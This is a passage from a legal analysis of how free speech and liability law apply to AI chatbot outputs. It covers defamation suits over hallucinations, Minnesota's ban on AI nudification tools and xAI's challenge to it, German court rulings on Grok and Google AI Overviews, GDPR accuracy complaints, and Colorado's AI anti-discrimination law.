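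The actual malice standard fits AI cases awkwardly because a plaintiff needs evidence of what people at the company knew, and no employee sees the false statement before the user does. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, is suing Google over false statements about him that its AI tools allegedly produced. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's unusual theory for proving malice, which depends on output in which Google's own chatbot allegedly implicated the company. This evidence is doubtful, since a chatbot that invents facts about Starbuck may also invent facts about Google. The case is continuing after Google failed in July to have it dismissed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

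### The Florida State University case

The next ruling on chatbot speech may come from another Florida case. A gunman attacked Florida State University in April 2025, and the widow of a man he killed is suing OpenAI. She says that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct.

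Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* noted in July 2026 that courts had given no definitive guidance. The judge appears not to have ruled on OpenAI's request by early December, and could avoid the speech question by deciding that OpenAI owed the victims no duty. Any appeal would go to the Eleventh Circuit, which never had the chance to review *Garcia*.

The widow's lawsuit against OpenAI differs from Garcia because it concerns alleged help with a murder. Nobody has a First Amendment right to receive such help, so a user's rights give OpenAI less support if the widow can show that the answers amounted to help with the attack. OpenAI's position is much stronger if they were ordinary facts that the gunman could have looked up. A court may also ask whether a company must intend a crime to be liable for providing the means, an issue that arises again with tools for making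 fake nudes.

### AI advice after *Chiles*

States have begun to restrict chatbots that give professional advice. Illinois, for example, passed a law in 2025 against using AI to provide therapy. If a chatbot's advice is speech, then under *Chiles v. Salazar* a state cannot defend such a law just by calling therapy a treatment.

*Chiles* most clearly threatens laws that favour one kind of advice. A ban on all AI therapy is viewpoint-neutral but still content-based. A state would probably have to satisfy strict scrutiny, which would include explaining why warnings or human supervision would not be enough.

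This all assumes that the First Amendment covers a chatbot's advice, a question *Chiles* did not settle. Conway's order would help a state argue that it does not, and the listener theory would help the company argue that it does.

States have safer options. In *NIFLA*, the Supreme Court described malpractice suits as a traditional way to regulate professionals, and a negligence claim over an injury caused by a chatbot is closer to a malpractice suit than to a ban. A state can also forbid a company to present its chatbot as a licensed therapist, because the First Amendment does not protect a business that misleads customers about what they are buying. Garcia complained about characters with labels like "Psychologist".

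### Protecting minors after *Paxton*

States have more freedom when they protect children from sexual material. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Adults have a right to see much of this material, and they objected to identifying themselves. The Court applied intermediate scrutiny because children have no right to see the material and the law burdened adults only incidentally.

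A state could use the same reasoning to require age checks for sexual role-play with chatbots. It would have to change the Texas formula, because nobody can know what share of a chatbot's content will be sexual before people start talking to it, but it could apply the law to services that permit sexual conversations. Such a law might have covered some of the conversations in *Garcia*, and it should survive even if a court decides the output is speech.

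*Paxton* is much less helpful for rules about everything else companion chatbots do. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. It refused to treat violent content like sexual content, and it found that the state's studies did not prove that the games made children aggressive. A law that kept minors away from all companion chatbots would have the same problem, because most conversations with them are not sexual. The state would need to show with good evidence that the chatbots cause harm and explain why a narrower rule would not work.

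A government could more easily require a chatbot to remind users that it is not a person. The reminder is factual and hardly controversial, so it could qualify for the lenient *Zauderer* test if a court treats it as commercial speech. It would also address Garcia's complaint that the characters claimed to be real.

In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), a man had posed online as a suicidal nurse and urged people to kill themselves. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the state could punish him for assisting a suicide but could not make it a crime merely to encourage or advise one, because that law also covered people who argue for a right to die. A legislature that wanted to stop chatbots from encouraging suicide would have to write a narrower law. It could limit the rule to conversations with users who have said they are thinking of suicide, and still allow a chatbot to discuss the ethics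 of assisted dying with a philosophy student.

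## Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nudes

In May 2026 Minnesota became the first US state to ban AI tools that make realistic fake nudes of real people, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*. The law, HF 1606, makes the company behind a tool liable for every forbidden image a user generates with it, even if the company prohibited the image and tried to filter it out. xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits photographs, sued to block the law under the First Amendment. A federal appeals court suspended the law on 2 October while it considers the case, and there appears to have been no further ruling as of early December.

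### What HF 1606 forbids

As enacted, the Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app, program or other service from letting users access, download or use it to "nudify" an image or video. They also must not nudify one on a user's behalf. Nobody may advertise a service that does this.

An image is nudified if it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show, and looks so real that a reasonable person would believe the part is that individual's. The law therefore does not cover a crude cartoon. "Intimate part" has the same meaning as in another Minnesota statute, which Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* quotes. The term includes the genitals, groin, inner thigh, buttocks and breast.

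The law exempts services that require "technical skill", meaning that a human creator must use substantial skill and judgement to shape the result. Photoshop's owner, for example, would not face a penalty if someone spent hours using it to make a fake nude.

The state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person in the picture can also sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

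HF 1606 lacks several conditions common in laws about sexual images. It applies even if the person in the picture consented and nobody else saw the result. It also imposes strict liability, so the state need not prove that the company knew about the image, intended it or was careless, and good safeguards are not a defence.

### The lawsuit so far

Only one legislator voted against HF 1606. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, and asked for an emergency order two days later. Judge Donovan Frank refused the order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) quotes his view that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have acted sooner. He also thought the public interest strongly favoured the state.

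Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), written after the July order, calls the reasoning about delay a bit odd, because from 1 August a single edited picture could cost the company $500,000. Frank did not decide whether the law violates the First Amendment. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he called the constitutional issues "complex" and promised to consider them fully. He would have to address them to dismiss the case, as the state has asked him to do.

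Frank also refused to suspend the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*). The company then asked the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit, which granted the injunction in one sentence, without giving reasons (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*).

Judges deciding such a request normally consider how likely the appeal is to succeed, whether the applicant would suffer irreparable harm in the meantime, and how an injunction would affect everyone else. The order therefore suggests that the appeal judges saw some merit in xAI's case and took its claim of urgency more seriously than Frank had. They did not say which of xAI's arguments impressed them, and they did not rule that HF 1606 is unconstitutional.

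The appeal could still end without an answer, because Frank's ruling was mostly about delay and harm. The Eighth Circuit resolved an appeal that way in February, when it refused to block Minnesota's separate law on election deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the legislator challenging that law had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction. xAI waited less than three months to ask for one.

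It is also unclear whom the October order protects. News reports describe the whole law as suspended, but xAI had asked only that the state not enforce it against xAI, according to the July order of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota. The owner of a small undressing app may therefore still face enforcement.

### Does the law regulate a tool or a picture?

Three women testified to a Minnesota House committee in February that a man they knew and trusted had made fake sexual images of them and dozens of others. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) quotes them. Jessica Guistolise said the man had used a family photo from her private Facebook account. She does not know where the images are now, so she expects to have to tell employers about them when she applies for jobs. Megan Hurley missed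 two months of work and went into debt.

The state also cites an estimate that one AI image tool produced three million sexualised images in 11 days, including 23,000 that depicted children. All Rise News, a legal news site, identifies the tool as Grok and traces the estimate to the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group. Not every sexualised image meets HF 1606's definition, so the law would have covered fewer than three million, though probably still a large number.

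xAI accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes of others without consent. It objects to the means. Minnesota answers that HF 1606 restricts what a product can do, not what anyone may say, and so regulates conduct. It borrows an analogy from a 2024 appeal court decision about software that breaks the digital locks on copyrighted works: selling lock picks to bookshop burglars has little to do with reading the books.

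The lock pick analogy fits an app that exists only to undress people. It fits Grok Imagine less well, because Grok Imagine makes the picture, whereas a lock pick produces no expression. To tell whether Grok Imagine has broken the law, someone also has to look at the picture and see which parts of the body it shows, which makes the law content-based under the usual definition. Minnesota says the law's purpose is to prevent harm and not to suppress ideas, but much of the harm occurs because people look at the picture and believe it. Calling HF 1606 a rule about tools may not help Minnesota much, since calling therapy a treatment did not help Colorado in *Chiles*.

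This matters only if the First Amendment covers the images. Minnesota says that xAI itself is not speaking, and xAI makes that easier to argue by describing Grok Imagine as a tool with which users create images. If the court agrees, xAI would have to rely on its users' rights, as Character Technologies did in Florida. The state objects that xAI can't assert the rights of users whom it bans for nudifying people. That objection is fair for a user who wants to make a fake nude of a classmate, but HF 1606 prohibits more than xAI's rules do. A user who wants a realistic picture of a shirtless senator, for example, wants the same outcome in this case as xAI does.

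### How much lawful expression does the ban reach?

xAI's main claim is overbreadth. US courts normally consider only whether a law is constitutional as applied to the person challenging it. In free speech cases they make an exception, and can strike down the whole law if it forbids a substantial amount of protected expression compared with what it may legitimately forbid. The reason for the exception is that people who fear a penalty may stay silent and never bring a case of their own.

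The company's examples include shirtless men, people in swimwear, and the governors J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers. Minnesota replies that the realism requirement excludes parody. But the statute's test is whether viewers would believe that the body part belongs to the person, not whether they would believe that the scene is real. Viewers could know that the governors never wrestled and still think that the chests look like theirs.

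The state also replies that a satirist can make the picture without an automatic tool. That option protects satirists who know Photoshop or can pay someone who does. By making this argument, the state concedes that the law can forbid a satirical picture because of how someone made it.

Minnesota accepts that HF 1606 applies when a tool takes a photograph of someone fully dressed and shows them in a Speedo. The state says the law protects people's choice about how much of their body to show. That is a good reason to forbid the picture if the person did not agree, but the law makes no exception for people who did. A clothes shop might offer an app that lets customers upload photographs of themselves to see how they would look in a swimsuit. If the results are realistic, the shop could owe a penalty for each picture, even though every customer asked for it. The state responds to the consent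 problem by saying that an adult who wants a nude photograph can simply take one, but that does not help the shop.

These examples may not be enough to defeat the law. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the Supreme Court told judges to consider the full range of a law's applications before striking it down, and Minnesota points out that xAI has offered no figures on how many lawful images the ban would prevent. The First Amendment does not protect many of the other images it would prevent, such as obscenity and sexual images of real children. If images of swimsuits and sumo wrestlers are a small share of the total, a court could leave HF 1606 in place and let people challenge particular penalties later.

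The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Minnesota supported an earlier version of the bill but now opposes the law, according to Techdirt. The ACLU accepts that the images do real damage, but thinks the final text failed to balance free expression with remedies for victims. The US Justice Department has also backed xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026).

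### Punishing the person who makes or shares the image

A legislature can avoid several of these problems by regulating the user. Minnesota already had a law against sharing real intimate images without consent, and the state's Supreme Court upheld it in *State v. Casillas* (2020). The court applied strict scrutiny and upheld the law because it was narrow, though HF 1606's defenders cite the case as if such images had no First Amendment protection. The law covered only people who intentionally shared an image when they knew or should have known that the person in it did not consent and had expected privacy. It also had exceptions, including one for matters of public interest. Techdirt complains that the legislature ignored this model when it wrote HF 1606.

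The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 takes a similar approach to fakes. It makes knowingly publishing them a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The platform knows from the request which image is at issue.

Minnesota argues that these laws work too late, and compares laws against sharing to setting out buckets instead of fixing a leak. Somebody has to discover a picture before anyone can ask for its removal, and some pictures circulate in places the police can't easily reach. The state also cites testimony that more than half of victims do not know who made the images.

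The objection is strong on deterrence. A 13-year-old with an undressing app is unlikely to think about the penalties, so a rule about tools would be justified even if every existing law worked as intended. But the objection does not explain why the ban lacks exceptions, since a ban on tools could still exempt pictures of people who consent to them.

A law that targets users rather than tools can still fail in court, as California's 2024 law against distributing deceptive election deepfakes did. Christopher Kohls had used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice in a mock campaign advertisement, and he challenged the law in *Kohls v. Bonta*. The law applied only to people who knew that the content was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Judge John Mendez still suspended most of it in October 2024, because it restricted political speech on the basis of content and the state had less restrictive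 options. Satire was allowed if it carried a label, but the required label would have filled the screen in Kohls's advertisement. Mendez later struck the law down, and California appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to the law firm Haynes Boone.

HF 1606 is easier to defend than California's law in one respect. Mendez relied on the traditional remedy for political falsehood, which is to answer it, and a candidate can do that by posting the real recording. A woman who announces that a nude picture of her is fake undoes little of the harm and may lead more people to look for it. But California's law had a stricter fault requirement than HF 1606, and it still lost in court. A deepfake law may need to require proof of knowledge to survive, but that requirement will not save a law that covers too much.

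### What must the company have known?

The main precedent on fault is *Smith v. California* (1959). A Los Angeles ordinance made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, whether or not he knew what was in it. The US Supreme Court accepted that the First Amendment does not protect obscene books, but struck the ordinance down. It reasoned that a bookseller who could be jailed for a book he had never opened would sell only books he had inspected. His customers would then lose access to lawful books too, which the Court called "a censorship affecting the whole public".

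*Smith* was a criminal case and HF 1606 imposes civil penalties, but the difference may not help Minnesota much. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court also required proof of fault in civil defamation suits, and a $500,000 penalty would deter a company at least as much as a fine for selling a book.

A hypothetical case shows how the law could lead a company to block lawful images. Suppose people in Minnesota ask a tool for 100,000 forbidden images in a year, and its filters stop 99.9 percent of them. The other 100 images could cost the company up to $50 million. The company could make the filters stricter, but they would also reject more beach photographs and medical illustrations. xAI says that it disabled nudification for Minnesota users after the law took effect, and it reported a rise of more than 10 percent in moderation of their image-editing prompts, according to *Minnesota’s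 AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026). The reasoning in *Smith* would lead us to expect such a rise. But the figure does not separate lawful requests from forbidden ones, so some of the increase may come from blocking images that the law forbids.

Some differences between an AI company and a bookseller favour the company, and others favour the state. A bookseller can read a book before selling it, but an AI company cannot inspect a picture that does not exist until a user asks for it. However, xAI built Grok Imagine and could turn the feature off, while a bookseller does not write the book and cannot change it. Manufacturers are often strictly liable for defective products, but in *Garcia* Judge Conway treated Character.AI as a product only for claims about its design. HF 1606 instead penalises a company for each picture.

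On the question of fault, Minnesota replies that xAI knows what people do with its tool. The company says that in 2026 it suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A jury might well find from these figures that xAI knew about the misuse in general. But HF 1606 would penalise even a company that didn't know, so Minnesota's reply supports a law that requires knowledge rather than this one.

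The state also relies on *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), in which the Supreme Court let film and music companies sue the distributors of file-sharing software because they could not realistically sue every user. The distributors were liable because they had promoted their software for copyright infringement. *Grokster* is a good precedent against apps that advertise with the slogan "Undress Any Girl You Want", whose owners plainly know what the apps are for. A fault requirement would barely weaken Minnesota's law against such apps. It matters for general-purpose tools, whose owners welcome most uses but would rather people didn't make fake nudes with them.

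A court could try to save HF 1606 by interpreting it narrowly. The statute says that an owner must not "allow" a user to nudify an image, and arguably an owner doesn't allow something they don't know about and have tried to prevent. Only the Minnesota Supreme Court can settle what "allow" means, although a federal court can ask it to. The second prohibition, on nudifying an image on a user's behalf, contains no word that could be read this way. The attorney general has not proposed this reading and instead defended strict liability.

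In *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, Kosseff (2026) says the case may soon clarify some of the limits on regulating AI. Any law that held a developer liable for every prohibited output, whether a fake nude or instructions for a weapon, would raise the question of fault. If the state had to prove that the developer knew about the particular output, it would almost never win, because no employee sees an output before the user does. If the state did not have to prove fault, the developer would have a reason to block anything that resembled the prohibited material.

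Recklessness is a plausible middle course, and in *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) the Supreme Court accepted it as enough to punish threats. A developer would be liable if it knew of a serious risk that its model would produce the prohibited material and unjustifiably ignored it. The evidence would include complaints, the developer's own test results, and how long it left a feature running after learning about the problem. This standard is weaker against a developer that never tests its model, because that developer knows of fewer risks. A legislature could address this by requiring tests, or by making a developer liable if it deliberately avoided learning of the risks.

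## False chatbot statements in European courts

When a chatbot makes a false statement, German courts order the company to stop repeating that statement and fine it only if the statement appears again. The company therefore knows what to block before it risks a fine. This is more lenient than Minnesota's law, which would penalise a company for images that none of its employees has seen. The person who complains in Germany does not have to prove fault, whereas Mark Walters had to in Georgia.

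In September 2025, the Hamburg Regional Court made such an order against xAI over a post by its chatbot, Grok. Other German courts have since ruled on AI-written search summaries and disagree about how far Google is responsible for the text. Free expression has played a small part in these cases.

### Grok's post about Campact

Campact is a German association that runs political campaigns. On 6 August 2025, Grok's public account on X answered a user with a list of German institutions that supposedly relied heavily on state funding. According to the list, a high share of Campact's money came from the federal government. Campact denied receiving any state money, directly or indirectly, and applied for an interim order.

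The order from the Hamburg regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) is only a few paragraphs long (LG Hamburg, 2025). The judges treated the post as a statement of fact. Because it damaged Campact's reputation, xAI had to show that it was probably true. The company had a chance to respond but offered nothing on this point, so the judges treated the claim as false.

It made no difference to the judges that an AI model had written the post. Because Grok describes its answers as based on facts, they expected users to give them particular weight. The Georgia judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ChatGPT.

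The judges attributed the post to xAI because it operates the account. They wrote that the company had "at any rate" made Grok's statements its own by presenting them there. German courts developed this test for websites that carry other people's content. Under the test, a company adopts someone else's words if a reasonable user would think it had taken responsibility for them. The test fits a chatbot awkwardly because no other person wrote the post. The words "at any rate" suggest that the judges recognized this and left open whether the statement had been xAI's own from the start.

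xAI is an American company, but the judges had jurisdiction because the post was in German, addressed German users and concerned a German association, as Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains. If xAI repeats the claim, it faces a fine of up to €250,000 each time.

The judges cited Campact's rights under the German constitution but did not mention any right of xAI's, including freedom of opinion. According to *LG Hamburg*, a report by the technology news site heise online, xAI could not have relied on freedom of expression. That is probably right for a damaging factual claim that the company did not try to prove. It would be less clear if Grok had called Campact a propaganda outfit, because that is an opinion, and a court would have to decide whether the opinion belonged to anyone.

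### Is a search summary Google's own statement?

Google's AI Overviews are harder to attribute than Grok's post, because they summarise other people's websites and appear above the ordinary search results. LG München I (2026), a Munich judgment of 28 May, concerned two related publishing companies. When someone typed the name of their online shop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The overview then began with "Yes", described the shop as known for dubious business practices, listed typical tricks such as subscription traps, and advised readers not to pay.

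The model had apparently confused the publishers with unrelated companies. Its first source was a law firm's warning that did not mention the publishers.

Google asked the Munich judges to apply the lenient rule that Germany's Federal Court of Justice uses for ordinary search results. Under that rule, a search engine has to act only after someone points out an obvious violation, because it cannot check every website and people could hardly use the internet without search engines. The judges refused because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. They also reasoned that Google could compare the text with its sources without contacting their authors, and that people can find things on the internet without an overview.

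The judges also worried that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the websites had never made these claims. This is a good reason to hold Google responsible for what its model invents, but a weaker one when an overview accurately repeats a website's false claim, because the publishers could then sue the website's author.

Google replied that users know they should check the links. The judges compared these users to people who read only newspaper headlines, and noted that an overview would be much less useful if everyone had to verify it.

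Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of the same product. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company complained that Google's AI texts listed cheap imitations when users asked for alternatives to its brands. A company infringes a trade mark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. The judges found that Google had not done so, because it did not steer the content of the texts and only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

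Lawyers disagree about whether the two rulings conflict. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) says they need not conflict, because the Berlin texts stayed close to their sources while the Munich overview went well beyond them. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) says the courts took markedly different views of what a search engine does, and that Berlin's is arguably more realistic.

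The results are compatible because trade mark law applies more narrowly. A magazine that reviews imitation perfumes is speaking for itself, but it isn't using the brand names to sell its own perfume. The reasoning is harder to reconcile, since the Munich judges stressed that only Google can influence the algorithms, while the Berlin judges stressed that Google does not steer the text. Both courts are partly right, because Google controls the system but does not choose the sentences. American judges face the same difficulty when they consider whether a developer speaks through its model.

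The Aachen Regional Court sided with the Munich court in September 2026. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case. When a doctor's name was entered into Google's AI Mode with the German word for suspension from duties, the answer said he had been suspended and criminally convicted, which had happened to another former professor. The doctor complained twice, and Google declined to act. The judges thought Google could have found the mistake by entering his objections into its own AI. That seems optimistic, because a model that confuses two professors might also accept a false denial from the one who was convicted.

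Complainants have also used competition law. In September 2025, a Frankfurt court refused to act against a Google AI overview about penis enlargement surgery because it was "ultimately not false" when read in full, according to PPC Land. The judges accepted that a false overview could unlawfully obstruct competitors, given Google's dominance in search. CMS's *Germany* reports that in May 2026 another German court ruled against a company whose chatbot had given false medical specialist titles. The company had denied responsibility for the chatbot's answers.

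### How Munich weighed Google's freedom of opinion

Unlike the Hamburg judges, the Munich judges considered free expression. They began by distinguishing facts from opinions. People must usually tolerate true statements of fact about themselves, but not false ones. Opinions get more protection because they cannot be true or false. The judges classed "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion, despite its factual element, because German courts define opinion broadly to protect free speech.

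The judges also accepted that Google can invoke freedom of opinion, even as a foreign company, but they gave its claim little weight. The opinion came from an algorithm and did not express any person's conviction, so they saw the overview mainly as business activity and only secondarily as a contribution to public debate. It also rested on a false link to other companies. The publishers' reputation therefore prevailed.

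The judges accepted that freedom of expression covered Google's overview but found that it protected the overview only weakly. This approach is more favourable to Google than the Florida court's was to Character Technologies. The judges weighed Google's interest in expressing itself but did not consider whether its users had a separate right to read the overview.

The judges relied on freedom of opinion to reject one of the publishers' requests, which was to ban the statement that the publishers sold subscriptions by dubious means. The judges said that the overview did not contain this statement, and that the law protects conclusions readers draw for themselves. The first point is odd, because the overview reproduced in the judgment ends by warning of a known scheme that sells subscriptions in that way.

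The ruling is provisional. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google would appeal, and there appears to have been no appeal decision by early December.

### ChatGPT and the GDPR's accuracy principle

People can also complain to a privacy regulator. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or correct errors. It protects only individuals, so the Munich publishers could not use it.

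Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to Fortune (2025), it falsely answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and gone to prison for 21 years. In March 2025 he complained to Norway's data protection authority with help from noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation. The organisation wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model to stop producing inaccurate results.

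The GDPR suits Holmen better than defamation law, which normally requires that somebody else saw the statement. It may also reach further than the Hamburg order, which concerned one post. OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but noyb's lawyer Joakim Söderberg said this was not enough, according to Dawn (2025), and a disclaimer does not correct a false statement. OpenAI could answer that accuracy under the GDPR depends on the purpose for which a company uses data, and that a language model predicts text and is not a register of facts. That answer is less convincing because people use ChatGPT to look each other up.

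The evidence is thin because noyb released only one screenshot of the conversation, and The Decoder could not reproduce the answer. An update has since let ChatGPT search the web, and it no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system. Before it can order a deletion, the regulator may have to decide whether a model's weights contain a false statement about someone or only make the model likely to produce one.

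The Irish regulator had taken over as lead authority by June 2025. About ten months after filing the case, noyb still listed it as pending, and no decision appears to have followed.

If the case reaches a court, OpenAI could invoke the free expression and information exception to the GDPR's right to erasure. It would have difficulty using the journalism exemption under Article 85. Neither is likely to protect a false murder accusation. In *TU and RE v. Google* (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that the right to inform the public does not include a right to spread inaccurate information. But the court required people who want a search result removed to show that the information is manifestly inaccurate, so that search engines need not investigate every complaint themselves.

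### What would Strasbourg say?

Neither the European Court of Human Rights nor the EU's Court of Justice appears to have considered whether a model's words count as expression. If xAI or Google challenged one of these orders before the Court of Human Rights, the judges could avoid that question by assuming that Article 10 applies and asking whether the order was necessary.

The Strasbourg court would distinguish facts from opinions much as the Munich court did. In *Lingens v. Austria* (1986), a journalist had called the Austrian chancellor's conduct immoral, and the Austrian courts fined him because he could not prove it. The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10, since nobody can prove an opinion. In later cases it added that an opinion still needs some basis in fact. The Campact order would probably survive an Article 10 challenge easily, because it concerns a factual claim,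 xAI did not try to prove that claim, and xAI can still say anything else about Campact.

The main Strasbourg case on responsibility for other people's words is *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015). Delfi, a large news site, published an article about a ferry company, and readers posted about 20 threats and insults aimed at its main shareholder. Delfi removed them on the day his lawyers complained, six weeks after publication. Estonian courts still ordered it to pay €320. The Grand Chamber found no violation by fifteen votes to two. It considered the context of the comments, Delfi's efforts to remove them, whether the victim could hold the commenters liable instead, and how severe the consequences were for Delfi.

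These factors mostly count against an AI company, because it runs its chatbot as a business and the victim has no human author to pursue. But the comments in *Delfi* included hate speech and incitement to violence, which a moderator could recognise at once, whereas a moderator could not tell just by reading a claim about an association's funding that it was false. In *MTE and Index.hu v. Hungary* (2016), the court found a violation of free expression where websites were held liable for comments that were offensive but not clearly unlawful. An AI company could use that case to argue that it should be liable only after being told of the error. Google could not benefit from such a rule in Munich or Aachen, because it had received complaints and left the text for the courts to judge.

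*Magyar Jeti v. Hungary* (2018) may be closer to the search cases. A Hungarian news site linked to an interview containing a defamatory claim, and the national courts held the site liable for the link alone. The Strasbourg court found a violation and said that judges should ask whether the site had endorsed or repeated the claim. An overview that begins with "Yes" arguably does both, while a list of search results does neither.

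Chatbot users could also invoke their own right to receive information. In *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* (2015), three academics successfully challenged a block on YouTube that had cut them off from material they used in their work. A ban on one false sentence would not deprive Grok's users of anything comparable.

A company that must prevent its chatbot from repeating a falsehood about someone may find it easiest to stop the chatbot from discussing that person at all. In 2024, users found that ChatGPT would break off when an answer included certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue over a false bribery claim. If a politician could get their name blocked with a dubious complaint, voters would lose accurate information as well. A court could reduce this risk by banning only the particular statement, as the Hamburg judges did, and by requiring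 evidence that it is false.

### Labels for deepfakes

The EU has chosen a lighter rule for realistic fakes in general. Under Article 50 of its AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. A deepfake here means an image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals would give some companies more time to meet a separate duty to mark AI outputs so that software can detect them, but would not change the date for labelling deepfakes.

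If a deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the maker need only disclose the deepfake in a way that does not spoil the work. A film could do this in its credits. Christopher Kohls's mock campaign advertisement would be much easier to publish under this rule than under California's. The word "evidently" is a problem for some satire, which works by fooling people for a moment.

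A labelling rule compels speech, but the label is short and factual and leaves the content available, so the rule should be fairly easy to defend under Article 10. A label would not have helped Campact or Holmen. Article 50 requires labels on some published text about matters of public interest, but everyone who read Grok's post could already see that an AI had written it, though not that it was wrong.

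Grünecker argues that the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI content supports Berlin's approach, because the code does not treat AI providers as having authored everything their models produce. That inference seems weak, since the code is about transparency. The Munich judges noted that the AI Act leaves other legal remedies intact, so a company that labels its output correctly may still be liable for its content.

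## Government demands to change how a model behaves

A government can go beyond penalising or labelling particular outputs and demand changes to a model, or to the terms on which its developer supplies it. xAI says that Colorado did this with a 2024 law against discrimination by AI systems. A court paused enforcement of that law before ruling on xAI's First Amendment claim. In 2026 the US Defense Department told Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to lift two limits on military use, and excluded the company from defence work when it refused. Two federal courts have ruled on Anthropic's First Amendment claim, and they disagree about why the government acted.

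### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's SB 24-205 covers "high-risk" AI systems, which play a substantial part in important decisions about people. LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026) lists the areas covered as education, employment, financial services, healthcare and housing. Developers of these systems must take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours them because of a characteristic such as race or sex. Because impact counts, the duty can apply even if nobody meant to discriminate. For example, a lender's model that isn't given applicants' race might still reject more Black applicants because it relies on home addresses.

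Only Colorado's attorney general can enforce the state's AI Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado’s AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). xAI sued on 9 April 2026 to block the law, which was due to take effect on 30 June. It argued that developing a model is an "expressive act", as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports, and that the law would make it alter Grok's training, instructions and outputs. Its court complaint said developers would have to "embed the state’s preferred views into the very fabric of AI systems", according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s xAI Sues Colorado Over AI Anti-Discrimination Law* (2026).

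The natural reply is that Colorado regulates decisions rather than views. In *Sorrell*, the Supreme Court said that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring may require an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign, because the ban targets the hiring and affects the sign only incidentally. A credit score is even less like an opinion than the sign is. Some high-risk systems produce prose, such as a written assessment of a job candidate, but discrimination law would still apply to the employer if a manager had written the same assessment.

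xAI could answer with *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not use an earlier anti-discrimination law to make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples. The websites would have expressed messages that the designer opposed. A ranking of loan applicants doesn't express a message in the same way, so this precedent helps xAI only if changing the ranking also changes what Grok says elsewhere.

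The same model may rank CVs for one customer and discuss affirmative action with another, so if xAI retrained Grok to produce more equal rankings, Grok's answers about affirmative action might change too. But the developer's duty covers only foreseeable risks from the uses it intended and contracted for. xAI could adjust the hiring product alone, or decline to sell Grok for hiring. It would need evidence that neither option works before a court could treat a rule about hiring as a rule about Grok's opinions.

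xAI also alleges viewpoint discrimination, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). The law exempts the use of a system to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which xAI can describe as favouring one side of a political argument. The comparison with *Chiles* is weak, however. Colorado's therapy law allowed one kind of conversation and banned another, whereas this exemption concerns how companies select people.

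### Washington joins the case

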